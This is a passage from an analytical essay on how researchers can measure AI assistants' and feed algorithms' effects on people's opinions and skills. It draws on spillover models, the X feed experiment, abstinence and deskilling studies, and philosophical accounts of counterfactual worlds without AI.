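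Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. A short conversation can evidently change which words people use, at least for a few minutes.

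*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a moderate rise in words associated with AI in 22.1 million words of podcast conversation, while synonyms of those words showed no clear change. The paper leaves open whether AI caused the rise or the language was changing anyway. Using synonyms as the comparison has a weakness, because if speakers say "delve" where they used to say "explore", ChatGPT has affected both words. To try to avoid this, Yakura and colleagues matched words on past frequency instead, since words with similar meanings "would contaminate the counterfactual".

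Later, "delve" became less common again, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below its predicted frequency in science and technology podcasts. The decline began around the time the public learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. If speakers now avoid it for that reason, AI is still affecting their language, even though they sound less like ChatGPT. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than predicted.

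Podcasts cannot show whether a speaker learned a word such as "delve" from a chatbot or from another person, but listeners who never use AI hear it either way. Hearing "delve" does little harm, but the word is useful evidence because it is easy to count and researchers can check whether its use changed after ChatGPT's release. If a reporter takes an argument about rents from an AI assistant, researchers have no similar way to trace it in the article's readers.

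### When other people's use matters more than your own

When AI use by some people affects others who don't use it, the effect is a spillover. A simple formula shows what spillovers do to an experiment:

Y = b + d·a + s·p

Here Y is a person's support for rent control, and b is what it would be if nobody had AI. a is 1 if she uses an assistant and 0 if she doesn't, and d is the effect of her own use. p is the share of people who use one, and s is the effect on her of a change from nobody else using AI to everybody else using it.

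Suppose d = 2, s = 5 and p = 0.9. A user's support is then b + 2 + 4.5, and a non-user's is b + 4.5. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals measures the difference, 2. But if everyone had AI, support would be b + 2 + 5, and if nobody had it, support would be b, so the total effect is 7. A larger experiment would only estimate the 2 more precisely.

The effect such an experiment finds can even have the opposite sign from the total effect. If s were −5 and Y measured how well off people are, each person would gain 2 points from using AI and so would keep using it. But everyone would be 3 points worse off than if nobody used it, so they would prefer that it didn't exist.

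Social media seem to have put many students in this position. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would want, or would pay, for a four-week break from TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could act on their answers with real payments. The averages were as follows:

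| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves and everyone else stays | User wants $55 | User wants $47 |
| A user leaves while other students also get offers to leave | User wants $39 | User wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together: users' answers | User would pay $24 | User would pay $6 |
| The same, with non-users' answers included | Student would pay $43 | Student would pay $9 |

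An experiment that paid individual users to quit TikTok would suggest that four weeks of the app are worth $55 to them. Yet the same users would pay an average of $24 for everybody on campus to lose it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about map apps, which have no social side. Only 5% of students would have preferred a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

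Of the students who did not use TikTok, 83% were willing to pay something for the others to leave it. Since they did not use the app themselves, they can only have wanted to avoid the effects that other people's use had on them. A researcher who used them as a control group would be comparing users with people whom TikTok had made worse off, and would overestimate how much the app benefits its users.

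For TikTok, d in the formula is about $55 and d + s is about −$24, so s is roughly −$79. The formula fits imperfectly because it treats d as fixed, while the second row of the table shows that using TikTok is worth less to a student when fewer others use it. A better version would let d depend on p.

These amounts reflect what students expected to feel, which may differ from how a month without TikTok would have affected them. The joint break was also uncertain. According to an earlier paper on the experiment, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the break would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at a university signed up, and students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. The results also may not carry over to AI assistants, which people can enjoy without any friends on the same service. Similar pressure seems most likely where people compete, for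 instance if a student uses an assistant for essays mainly because her classmates do.

### Randomizing whole towns

Experimenters can include some spillovers in their estimate by randomizing whole groups. Suppose they could give an assistant to everyone in some towns and keep AI away from everyone in others. If people were affected only by others in the same town, average support would be b + 7 in the towns with AI and b in the towns without it, so they would measure the full effect of 7.

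The experiment would find less if some of the influence came from outside the town. Suppose 3 of the 5 points in s come from people in the same town and 2 come from the rest of the country, through national news, films and politicians' speeches. If 90% of the country uses AI, the outside influence adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 points in every town. Support is then b + 2 + 3 + 1.8 in the towns with AI and b + 1.8 in the towns without it. The difference is 5, which leaves out the 2 points that come from outside.

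Experimenters could also give assistants to a random half of the residents in a third set of towns. Non-users there would be at b + 1.5 + 1.8, which is 1.5 points above people in the towns without AI. This gap would measure the spillover within towns but not the outside influence, which is the same everywhere.

Randomizing larger groups would capture more of the spillovers. Randomizing whole countries would capture most of them, but there are few countries, and articles, software and films cross borders. Larger groups also make estimates less precise, because people in the same town influence one another and share local news. As a result, 20 towns of 10,000 residents provide much less information than 200,000 unconnected people would.

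Refusals and rule-breaking would also get worse. In METR's second experiment, many developers would not give up AI for some of their tasks, and here a whole town would have to give it up for everything. Employers would have to take part too, since 38% of employed US adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for tasks at work. Even if every resident complied, the town would not return to b on the first day, because people would still hold the opinions they had formed while using AI.

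## When switching a system off does not undo its influence

In the first example, the woman's support for rent control would fall from 70 to 60 if all AI vanished today, but it would be 45 if AI had never existed. The 15-point difference comes from past AI use, her own and other people's, which removing AI now doesn't undo. This is path dependence. Her present state depends on past exposure, so ending the exposure may not restore the earlier state.

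She may keep an opinion because she remembers the argument for it. But a system can also change her surroundings, which can keep influencing her after it is gone. If she joined a tenants' group because her assistant suggested it, the group will still send her its newsletter after she deletes the app. Social media offer the best evidence of this second kind of persistence, because researchers can look up which accounts people follow.

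### A feed that leaves followed accounts behind

Suppose a man reads a social media feed in chronological order, so that he only sees posts from accounts he follows. He then switches to an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others from accounts he doesn't follow. Some of the added posts come from tenants' activists, and he starts following three of them. A simple formula for his support for rent control is

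Y = b + g·n + h·r

Here b is his support without any influence from the algorithm, n is the number of activists he follows because the algorithm showed them to him, and g is the effect of each of those activists' posts. The variable r is 1 while the algorithm is on and 0 while it is off, and h is the effect of the extra posts he sees only while it is on.

Let b = 50, g = 2 and h = 0. Suppose also that he finds his three activists within seven weeks, follows no more after that, and never unfollows anyone. His support then depends on his history as follows:

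| History | Activists followed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed throughout | 0 | 50 |
| Algorithm on for the last seven weeks | 3 | 56 |
| Algorithm on for years | 3 | 56 |
| Algorithm on for years, then off for seven weeks | 3 | 56 |

An experiment that switches the algorithm on finds an effect of 56 − 50 = 6 points. Switching it off for long-time users shows no effect, because the comparison is between 56 and 56, even though those users would all be at 50 if they had never used it.

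Switching off has exactly zero effect only under these assumptions. If h were 1, switching on would add 7 points and switching off would remove 1. If he unfollowed an average of 2% of the activists each week, he would lose 0.8 points in the first seven weeks and half of the 6 points in about eight months. A short experiment could easily miss that decline. A zero effect also requires that the algorithm has finished changing whom he follows. If long-time users still added one activist every seven weeks, those who kept the algorithm would reach 58 while those who lost it stayed at 56, and switching off would appear to have an effect of 2 points.

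### The experiment on X's feed

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run both kinds of experiment at once, without the company's involvement. Their main sample was 4,965 active US users, 76% of whom had been on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final survey, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension that some participants installed showed 89% compliance.

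Random assignment produced four groups, and the table gives some of their answers and behaviour at the end, in per cent.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
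| Have a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The three groups that had used the algorithm resemble one another, as they do in the model. The group that stayed on the chronological feed is less conservative than all three on the three political questions. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction, roughly the distance from the middle of the sample to the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, well within what chance could produce. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other party.

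The two results differ significantly, which does not follow merely from one being significant and the other not. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by 0.124, but it rose by 0.017. The gap is 0.141, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.24 by a rough calculation from the published estimates. The data therefore rule out a full reversal within seven weeks, but not a small one of up to about 0.03.

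The evidence on followed accounts supports the model's explanation. The researchers recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative political activists than people who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed, so long-time users evidently kept following the accounts they already had.

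The browser extension provided a more direct test by recording the first 100 posts in both of a participant's feeds, including the one the participant was not using. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm than in those of people who had stayed chronological. There was no such difference before the experiment. If the first group had gone back to the chronological feed that day, they would have kept seeing more conservative posts than before. Only a minority of participants ran the extension, so this estimate is less certain than the main results.

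### Different people in the two comparisons

The people who had the algorithm switched on had previously chosen the chronological feed, while those who had it switched off had not. The algorithm could simply have more influence on the first group. Chronological users were slightly older, more often white and more often college graduates, and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person had started on. The effects did not differ significantly by predicted feed, but they did by actual feed.

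People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who kept theirs (22.7% against 20.9%), but the results held after applying a standard method for bounding the error that selective dropout can cause. Adjusting for people who ignored their assignment also changed little.

The researchers cannot rule out a difference that they did not measure. People who change a default setting may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when they lose it.

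X showed the algorithmic feed by default, so many of the chronological users had probably seen it before. If its influence never wore off, those people would already have followed the activists, and switching it on again should have done little. Perhaps they had left it quickly, or its earlier influence had faded, or the 2023 version promoted different accounts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, which have different implications for how long the effect lasts.

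No participant in the experiment moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back, though reports on the study often imply that some did. Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), states that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, calls the persistence a "ratchet effect" in T-invariant's interview *Social Networks* (2026), but adds, "We cannot claim how long the effect lasts".

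A direct test would randomly divide users of the chronological feed into three groups for 14 weeks. One group would keep the chronological feed, one would use the algorithm throughout, and one would use the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch back. The gap between the first and third groups would show how much influence remained after the algorithm was switched off. In the model, this gap would be the full 6 points.

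The accounts people follow may also explain why switching off an algorithm can have no political effect, as in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, while leaving a platform does have one. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who left Facebook for a time in 2018 became less polarised. In the model, a man who leaves the platform stops seeing the activists' posts and returns to 50. If he remembered their arguments and still found them convincing, he would stay at 56.

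### Opinions and skills after using an assistant

In the largest studies, much of the effect that a conversation with an assistant has on opinion fades. One would expect this if nothing else repeats the assistant's arguments, since a conversation doesn't leave behind a list of followed accounts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 2,782 people about their views again 5 to 10 months after a conversation, and the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A separate experiment on donations to charity found no detectable effect after four and a half months.

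The remaining 1.9 points are more than a steady decline would leave. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly while a small part lasts much longer.

Some smaller studies found that effects did not fade, though only over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 participants, a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was slightly larger after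 two weeks than at first, but the study had only about 50 participants, so that increase could easily be due to chance.

All these studies followed people after one or a few conversations, and the participants could keep using AI afterwards. The studies therefore do not show how much influence remains when someone gives up an assistant after years of daily use.

Whether AI's effect on skills lasts after the AI is removed depends on how people used it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a random half to use AI. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gains lasted among students who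 had asked the AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed to begin with.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found harm instead. They had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI that already had the answers, and then removed the AI without warning. In their first experiment, people who lost the AI solved 57% of the remaining problems, against 74% for people who never had it. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion with the AI's help. In a second experiment, they tested everyone's ability beforehand and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. The final problems came only minutes after the AI was removed, so the gap may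 reflect a brief loss of rhythm or motivation more than a lasting loss of skill.

Studies of doctors cover longer periods. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps (growths that may become cancerous) on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

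*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI, a sequence the X experiment lacked. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
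| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate was also higher after AI was removed than before it was introduced, but this was partly because the patients differed, and adjustment removed most of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that such a loss may disappear once AI is gone. This is plausible because doctors without AI have to practise finding polyps themselves. But some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

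The Norwegian study also had no control group. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, so their rate would probably have changed even without AI. Returning to their earlier rate could therefore mean that AI had no lasting effect, or that it held back an improvement they would otherwise have made.

People who learn a job with AI from the beginning have no earlier unaided performance to return to. Researchers can only compare them with people who trained without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with six doctors and reports better later performance after training with AI, but six doctors are too few to be conclusive.

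### What an abstinence study measures

In an abstinence study, researchers ask current users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They blocked more than thirty assistants so that participants could not easily switch. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that abstained throughout than in the one-day group, and its members saw more people in person. Some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI.

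The break had effects that outlasted it. Two weeks after people could use AI again, those who had taken the long break were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also said they used AI less, although the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. Neither quitting AI nor resuming it after a break necessarily returns people to how they were before.

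The study gives good evidence about what happens when someone like these participants stops using AI for two weeks while everyone else carries on. It excludes people who would not stop for $40 a week, and it says little about what years of use had already done to those who agreed. That earlier effect is a separate part of the total:

(now − never) = (now − after quitting) + (after quitting − never)

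If all AI vanished, the equation for the woman would be 25 = 10 + 15. An abstinence study can at best estimate the first term on the right, and if she alone quits, it also leaves out the influence of other people's AI use. Even if the result is zero, the second term could be any size, as in the model of the feed. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state, but this doesn't show that AI had never affected it.

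The second term can also be negative, and then abstinence exaggerates how much AI has helped people. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the solve rate was 6 percentage points lower among people who had lost the AI than among people who never had it. A researcher who treated the first group as if they had never had AI would overestimate its benefit by those 6 points. Someone who gives up an assistant today may likewise be out of practice at searching for information, or out of touch with the friends she used to ask.

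A longer abstinence study would give temporary effects time to fade, as the effects of lost practice may have done among the doctors, but it would not remove the influence of accounts people still follow or groups they have joined. To estimate the effect of starting to use a system, researchers have to recruit people who have not used it and give it to some of them. Adults who have avoided assistants until now may react differently from early adopters. Even a perfect experiment on them would not reveal the woman's own 45, if a definite figure exists.

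## Is a world without AI unknown or undefined?

The example stipulated that the woman would be at 45 had AI never existed. In real life, researchers could lack that figure for two reasons. There may be a fact about what she would think, but no way to find it out. Or the question may have no single answer, like the question of how many hills there are in Scotland, which depends on what counts as a hill. Better experiments could bring researchers closer to the figure in the first case, but in the second there would be no single figure to find until somebody asked a more exact question.

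Philosophers have argued about this choice even for everyday claims, because chance affects almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes three positions. Alan Hájek thinks most claims about what would have happened are false, since there is always a tiny physical chance that things would have gone otherwise. Orri Stefánsson thinks such a claim can still be true, but that this chance prevents us from knowing it. Alexander Kocurek thinks Hájek's argument shows at most that these claims are unsettled. "She would be at 45" could therefore be false, true but unknowable, or neither true nor false.

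Researchers can mostly avoid this dispute by asking about probabilities and averages. There may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it, but the chance of heads would have been 50%. In the same way, "she would most likely be between 40 and 50" could be a definite answer. A harder problem is that "without AI" describes many worlds, and the most likely figure may differ between them.

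### The closest world without AI

Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the most popular philosophical theory of claims about what would have happened. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. On their theory, "if the glass had fallen, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in the closest possible worlds where it falls. The closest worlds are those most like ours, so worlds where a cushion suddenly appears under the glass don't count.

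Likeness is vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The answer depends on whether the speaker holds fixed the weapons of the 1950s or those Caesar knew. Lewis regarded this vagueness as a strength of the theory, because claims about what would have happened are vague in the same way.

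He later proposed a ranking of the criteria for how close a possible world is to ours. The most important is that it has no large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is that it matches actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is that it has no small violations either. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. This explains why there would have been a nuclear war if Richard Nixon had pressed the button, even though a world where a short circuit stopped the missiles would look more like ours.

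If the woman alone refuses to use AI from today, Lewis's ranking gives a fairly clear result. History stays the same until this morning, when a small change in her brain leads her to delete the app. The result is less clear for a ban in 2022, which could apply in one country or in all of them, and could cover only chatbots or also translation software and recommendation feeds.

A world where nobody ever invented AI is harder still to identify. Stopping one researcher in 2017 would not have been enough, since many others were working on similar ideas. Stopping all of them at once would take many separate changes, which together look like the widespread violation that Lewis's ranking avoids. The alternative is one small change much earlier, but nobody knows which event was the last that could have prevented AI. If history departs from ours in the 1950s, the internet and the housing market may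 also turn out differently. Part of the difference between the woman's 70 and her support in that world would then have nothing to do with assistants. (Some designers of impact penalties avoid this problem by defining "off" through a chance event, such as a start signal that fails to arrive.)

Several worlds may also be equally close. Suppose the woman is at 45 in one of them and at 60 in another. Neither Lewis's account nor Stalnaker's then gives her a single figure. For Lewis, a claim is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds, so it is false that she would be at 45 and false that she would be at 60. Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, but if nothing determines which world that is and the candidates disagree about a claim, he treated the claim as neither true nor false.

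### What holds under every specification

Some claims can be settled despite this vagueness, in the sense that they hold under every reasonable specification of "without AI". The linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of counterfactuals has a similar requirement. In her theory, we judge what would have happened by combining the supposition with as many background facts as can consistently be kept. There may be several such combinations, and the claim is true only if it follows from all of them.

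Suppose the woman's brother also uses an assistant. The table compares his present views on two subjects with what they would be in three worlds, and gives the effect of AI on his support in points.

| "Without AI" means | Nuclear power | Car-free streets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever invented it | 8 | 8 |
| Governments banned it in 2022 | 5 | 3 |
| He alone refuses it from today | 3 | −1 |

AI has raised his support for nuclear power by 3 to 8 points under all three specifications, so the direction of the effect is settled but its size is not. For car-free streets, neither is settled. His sister could truthfully say that AI made him keener on them, and he could truthfully reply that he would be slightly keener if he gave up AI.

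The three rows answer different questions, and the brother and sister can often choose one. If the brother is deciding whether to delete the app, only the last row matters. But people often say that AI has changed someone's mind without thinking of any of these worlds, and the rule still identifies which of their claims are safe. It also applies to details left open after someone chooses a world, such as which products the 2022 ban covered.

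The rule depends heavily on the word "reasonable". The claim about nuclear power is no longer settled if someone adds a fourth world with an effect of −2. Some worlds are easy to exclude, such as one where AI is missing because a war destroyed the computer industry, since nobody asking about AI's influence wants to include the effects of a war. Other cases are less obvious, and people with different purposes can reasonably disagree about which worlds to include.

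### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have had the same argument about body weight. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman criticised studies that compared the death rates of people with different body mass indexes (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height). Suppose researchers want to know how long a man with a BMI of 35 would live if his BMI were 25. He could lower it by exercising, eating less or taking up smoking, and he might die at a different age in each case, so "his lifespan at a BMI of 25" isn't one number. Hernán and Taubman concluded that researchers should specify the interventions they are comparing. "Without AI" has the same problem, because a person can be without AI in several ways that lead to different results.

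Hernán later stated the principle as "causal questions are well-defined when interventions are well-specified". Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) quote and criticise this line in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, objecting in particular to the demand that humans be able to carry out the intervention. Heat waves kill people although nobody can stop them, and doctors had good reason to think that high cholesterol caused heart disease long before they had statins to lower it. This objection seems right, and the fact that nobody can remove AI from the past doesn't alone make its effects undefined.

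The computer scientist Judea Pearl goes further in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He defines the effect of obesity through an imaginary minimal change that sets a person's obesity to some level and alters nothing else directly, so the body responds in its usual way. Diet and exercise are crude ways to make that change, and have side effects of their own. He compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Knowing the effect of obesity is also useful, because if it had no effect on anything you cared about, you could turn down a drug that reduces it without asking how the drug works.

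Pearl's reply works less well for AI than for body weight. A minimal change that removes AI today leaves everyone's memories, jobs and newspapers as they are, so it shows only what would happen if all AI vanished today. People also ask about a world that never had AI. To reach that world, a modeller has to remove AI at every past moment and work out how reporters, voters and software companies would have responded over many years. Pearl would say that their responses exist whether or not anyone knows them, just as the heart responds to fat in the blood whether or not doctors understand how. But hearts respond in much the same way from one decade to the next, while a company's response depends on what its rivals invent. Pearl also accepts that an "either-or" instruction, such as painting a wall red or blue, produces a range of values. Removing AI is such an instruction unless someone says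 what people would use instead.

Tyler VanderWeele, another epidemiologist, takes a position between these two. His *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"* (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well-defined if the imagined state, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, fixes a single outcome for each person, or a single set of probabilities, even if nobody could bring that state about. It is easy to imagine a patient taking pill A instead of pill B while everything else stays the same. It is much harder to imagine a town at 30 degrees instead of 40, because the wind, the air pressure and the weather in the next town would also have to differ, and they could differ in many ways. Pearl would hold all of those fixed and change only the temperature, but VanderWeele thinks the question leaves open what happens to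 them.

One person's refusal to use AI is like the pill, and a world that never had AI is like the temperature. But VanderWeele regards ambiguity as a matter of degree and points out that it depends on the outcome, so choosing a coarser outcome can remove it. Suppose the brother's support for nuclear power is now 60, so it would be 52, 55 or 57 in the three worlds. His exact support without AI is ambiguous, but it would be above 50 in all three, so AI did not turn him from an opponent into a supporter.

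VanderWeele also describes how, under certain assumptions, researchers can interpret a single estimate for an ambiguous exposure as an average over its versions, weighted by how often each occurs. This makes sense for obesity, because people become heavy or thin in various ways and researchers could in principle count how many do so in each way. For the brother's views on car-free streets, equal weights give (8 + 3 − 1) / 3, or about 3.3 points. If the last world gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, the result is 0.3 points. Researchers can't use data to choose between these weights, because the first two worlds never occurred.

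### The American economy without railroads

The most famous attempt to work out what a whole society would have been like without a technology concerns railroads. Historians used to think that railroads were indispensable to the growth of the United States in the nineteenth century. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel tried to calculate what the economy of 1890 would have been like if nobody had invented them. The economic historian Lance Davis explains Fogel's method in a review essay on the book.

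Fogel assumed that Americans without railroads would have used boats and wagons instead. He first considered the trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South. For a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes between pairs of cities, he compared the cost of shipping by rail with the cost by water. To the water rates he added the costs they left out, such as those of lost cargoes, slower journeys and months when the canals froze. He found that the railroads saved 0.6% of gross national product (GNP) on this trade.

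Fogel then turned to shorter journeys within each region, where wagons were often the alternative and the savings were larger. He put the saving at 2.8% of GNP by comparing transport costs directly, and at 2.1% by using the value of farmland that would have been too remote to farm without railroads. But about three quarters of the lost land value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, and Fogel argued that a small extension of the canal network would have brought all of the lost land back into use. When he allowed for these unbuilt canals and for better roads, both estimates fell by more than half, to 1.2% and 1.0%.

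According to Davis, the book's main conclusion is that without railroads, Americans would not have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 until 31 March of that year.

Fogel's calculation has two weak points. He said that shippers would have chosen the cheapest routes, which he could have found by solving a well-known type of optimization problem. According to Davis, Fogel never solved it and used the routes he assumed the solution would contain. He also kept the origins and destinations of all shipments fixed, although farms and cities would surely have developed elsewhere. That assumption makes railroads look more important than they were, and Fogel chose it deliberately so that his errors would count against his own conclusion.

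Fogel's measure, the "social saving", is how much extra people would have to pay to do everything they do now without the new technology:

(old price − new price) × quantity used now

The social saving overstates the benefit of a technology that makes something much cheaper, because people would have bought far less at the old price (Leunig, 2010, *Social savings*). If passenger trains in England and Wales cut the price of travel to an eighth of the stagecoach fare, and demand reacted to price as one historian estimated, the social saving for 1865 is 4.5 times the benefit that passengers gained. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a woman asks a free AI assistant 50 questions a week, and a human adviser would charge $20 to answer each one. The social saving is $1,000 a week, but without the assistant she might have paid for one answer and done without the other 49.

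Later economists questioned Fogel's substitutes for the railroads. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, calculated the cheapest freight routes between all counties and estimated that removing the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 64%. More canals would have made up for only 13% of that loss, and better country roads for 20%, so farmland would still have lost about half its value. This loss is a share of land value, so it is not directly comparable with Fogel's shares of GNP. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, objected that Fogel had drawn the extra canals himself. In Swisher's model, transport firms decide which canals to build in a country without railroads, and the model implies a large loss of output by 1861.

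We can therefore estimate the effect of a pervasive technology if we specify what would have replaced it. All these estimates show that the railroads made the country richer, but the size of the gain depends on which canals people would have built instead, and economists still disagree about that after half a century of work.

Fogel's task was also easier than working out what people would think without AI. Canals still operated in 1890, so he could look up what they charged. A bushel of wheat is the same whether it arrives by train or by boat, but a newspaper's coverage of rents may differ if its reporters work without AI. And Fogel could assume that people would want bread and beef with or without railroads, whereas AI may change what people want.

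### The self who never used AI

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Few could, because a person comes from a particular egg and sperm, and almost any change in when her parents met or conceived would have produced someone else. Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. If a policy affects who is born, people who would not have existed without it usually cannot complain that it made them worse off.

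The problem will apply to more people as AI affects how couples meet and when they have children. A girl born in 2026 to parents who met through a recommendation algorithm would not have existed without AI, so even perfect evidence could not show what she would have wanted in a world without it. Researchers could compare her with similar children in an imagined world without AI, but that comparison would describe a population and would not show how AI changed her.

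The woman in the example was born long before chatbots, so a version of her does exist in worlds where AI was never invented. If researchers somehow established that this version is at 45, they would know how far AI had moved her. That would not by itself show that 45 is what she really thinks, or that the other 25 points are not her own view.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say they love their new life and would never go back. You cannot check this by imagining it, and their enthusiasm may be just another result of the change. Your present distaste for blood does not settle the matter either,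 since you would lose it. It is unclear whether the earlier or the later self should decide.

The never-exposed woman is in a similar position. She may oppose rent control only because she hasn't read the arguments that convinced the actual woman, who in turn may approve of it because of how the assistant presented them. If the figures it gave her were accurate, the fact that she would otherwise disagree is no reason to discount her present view, any more than people should discount what they learned at school. False figures would be a reason to discount it, even if she would have supported rent control just as much without AI.

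Asking an assistant about rents for a few months probably isn't a transformative experience. Most of her other values are unchanged, and she can use them to judge whether she is glad she changed her mind. Paul's problem is more serious for a man who has confided in a companion chatbot since childhood. Without the chatbot, he might have had different friends and different ideas of what friendship is for, and it is hard to see why the preferences he would have had then should overrule the ones he has now. They could still be a baseline for measuring how much the chatbot changed him, but not a standard for judging whether the change was good.

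### Smaller questions with definite answers

Some questions about AI's influence still have clear answers. The best examples come from experiments with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant had been set up to favour one side expressed that side's opinion more often in their posts and moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

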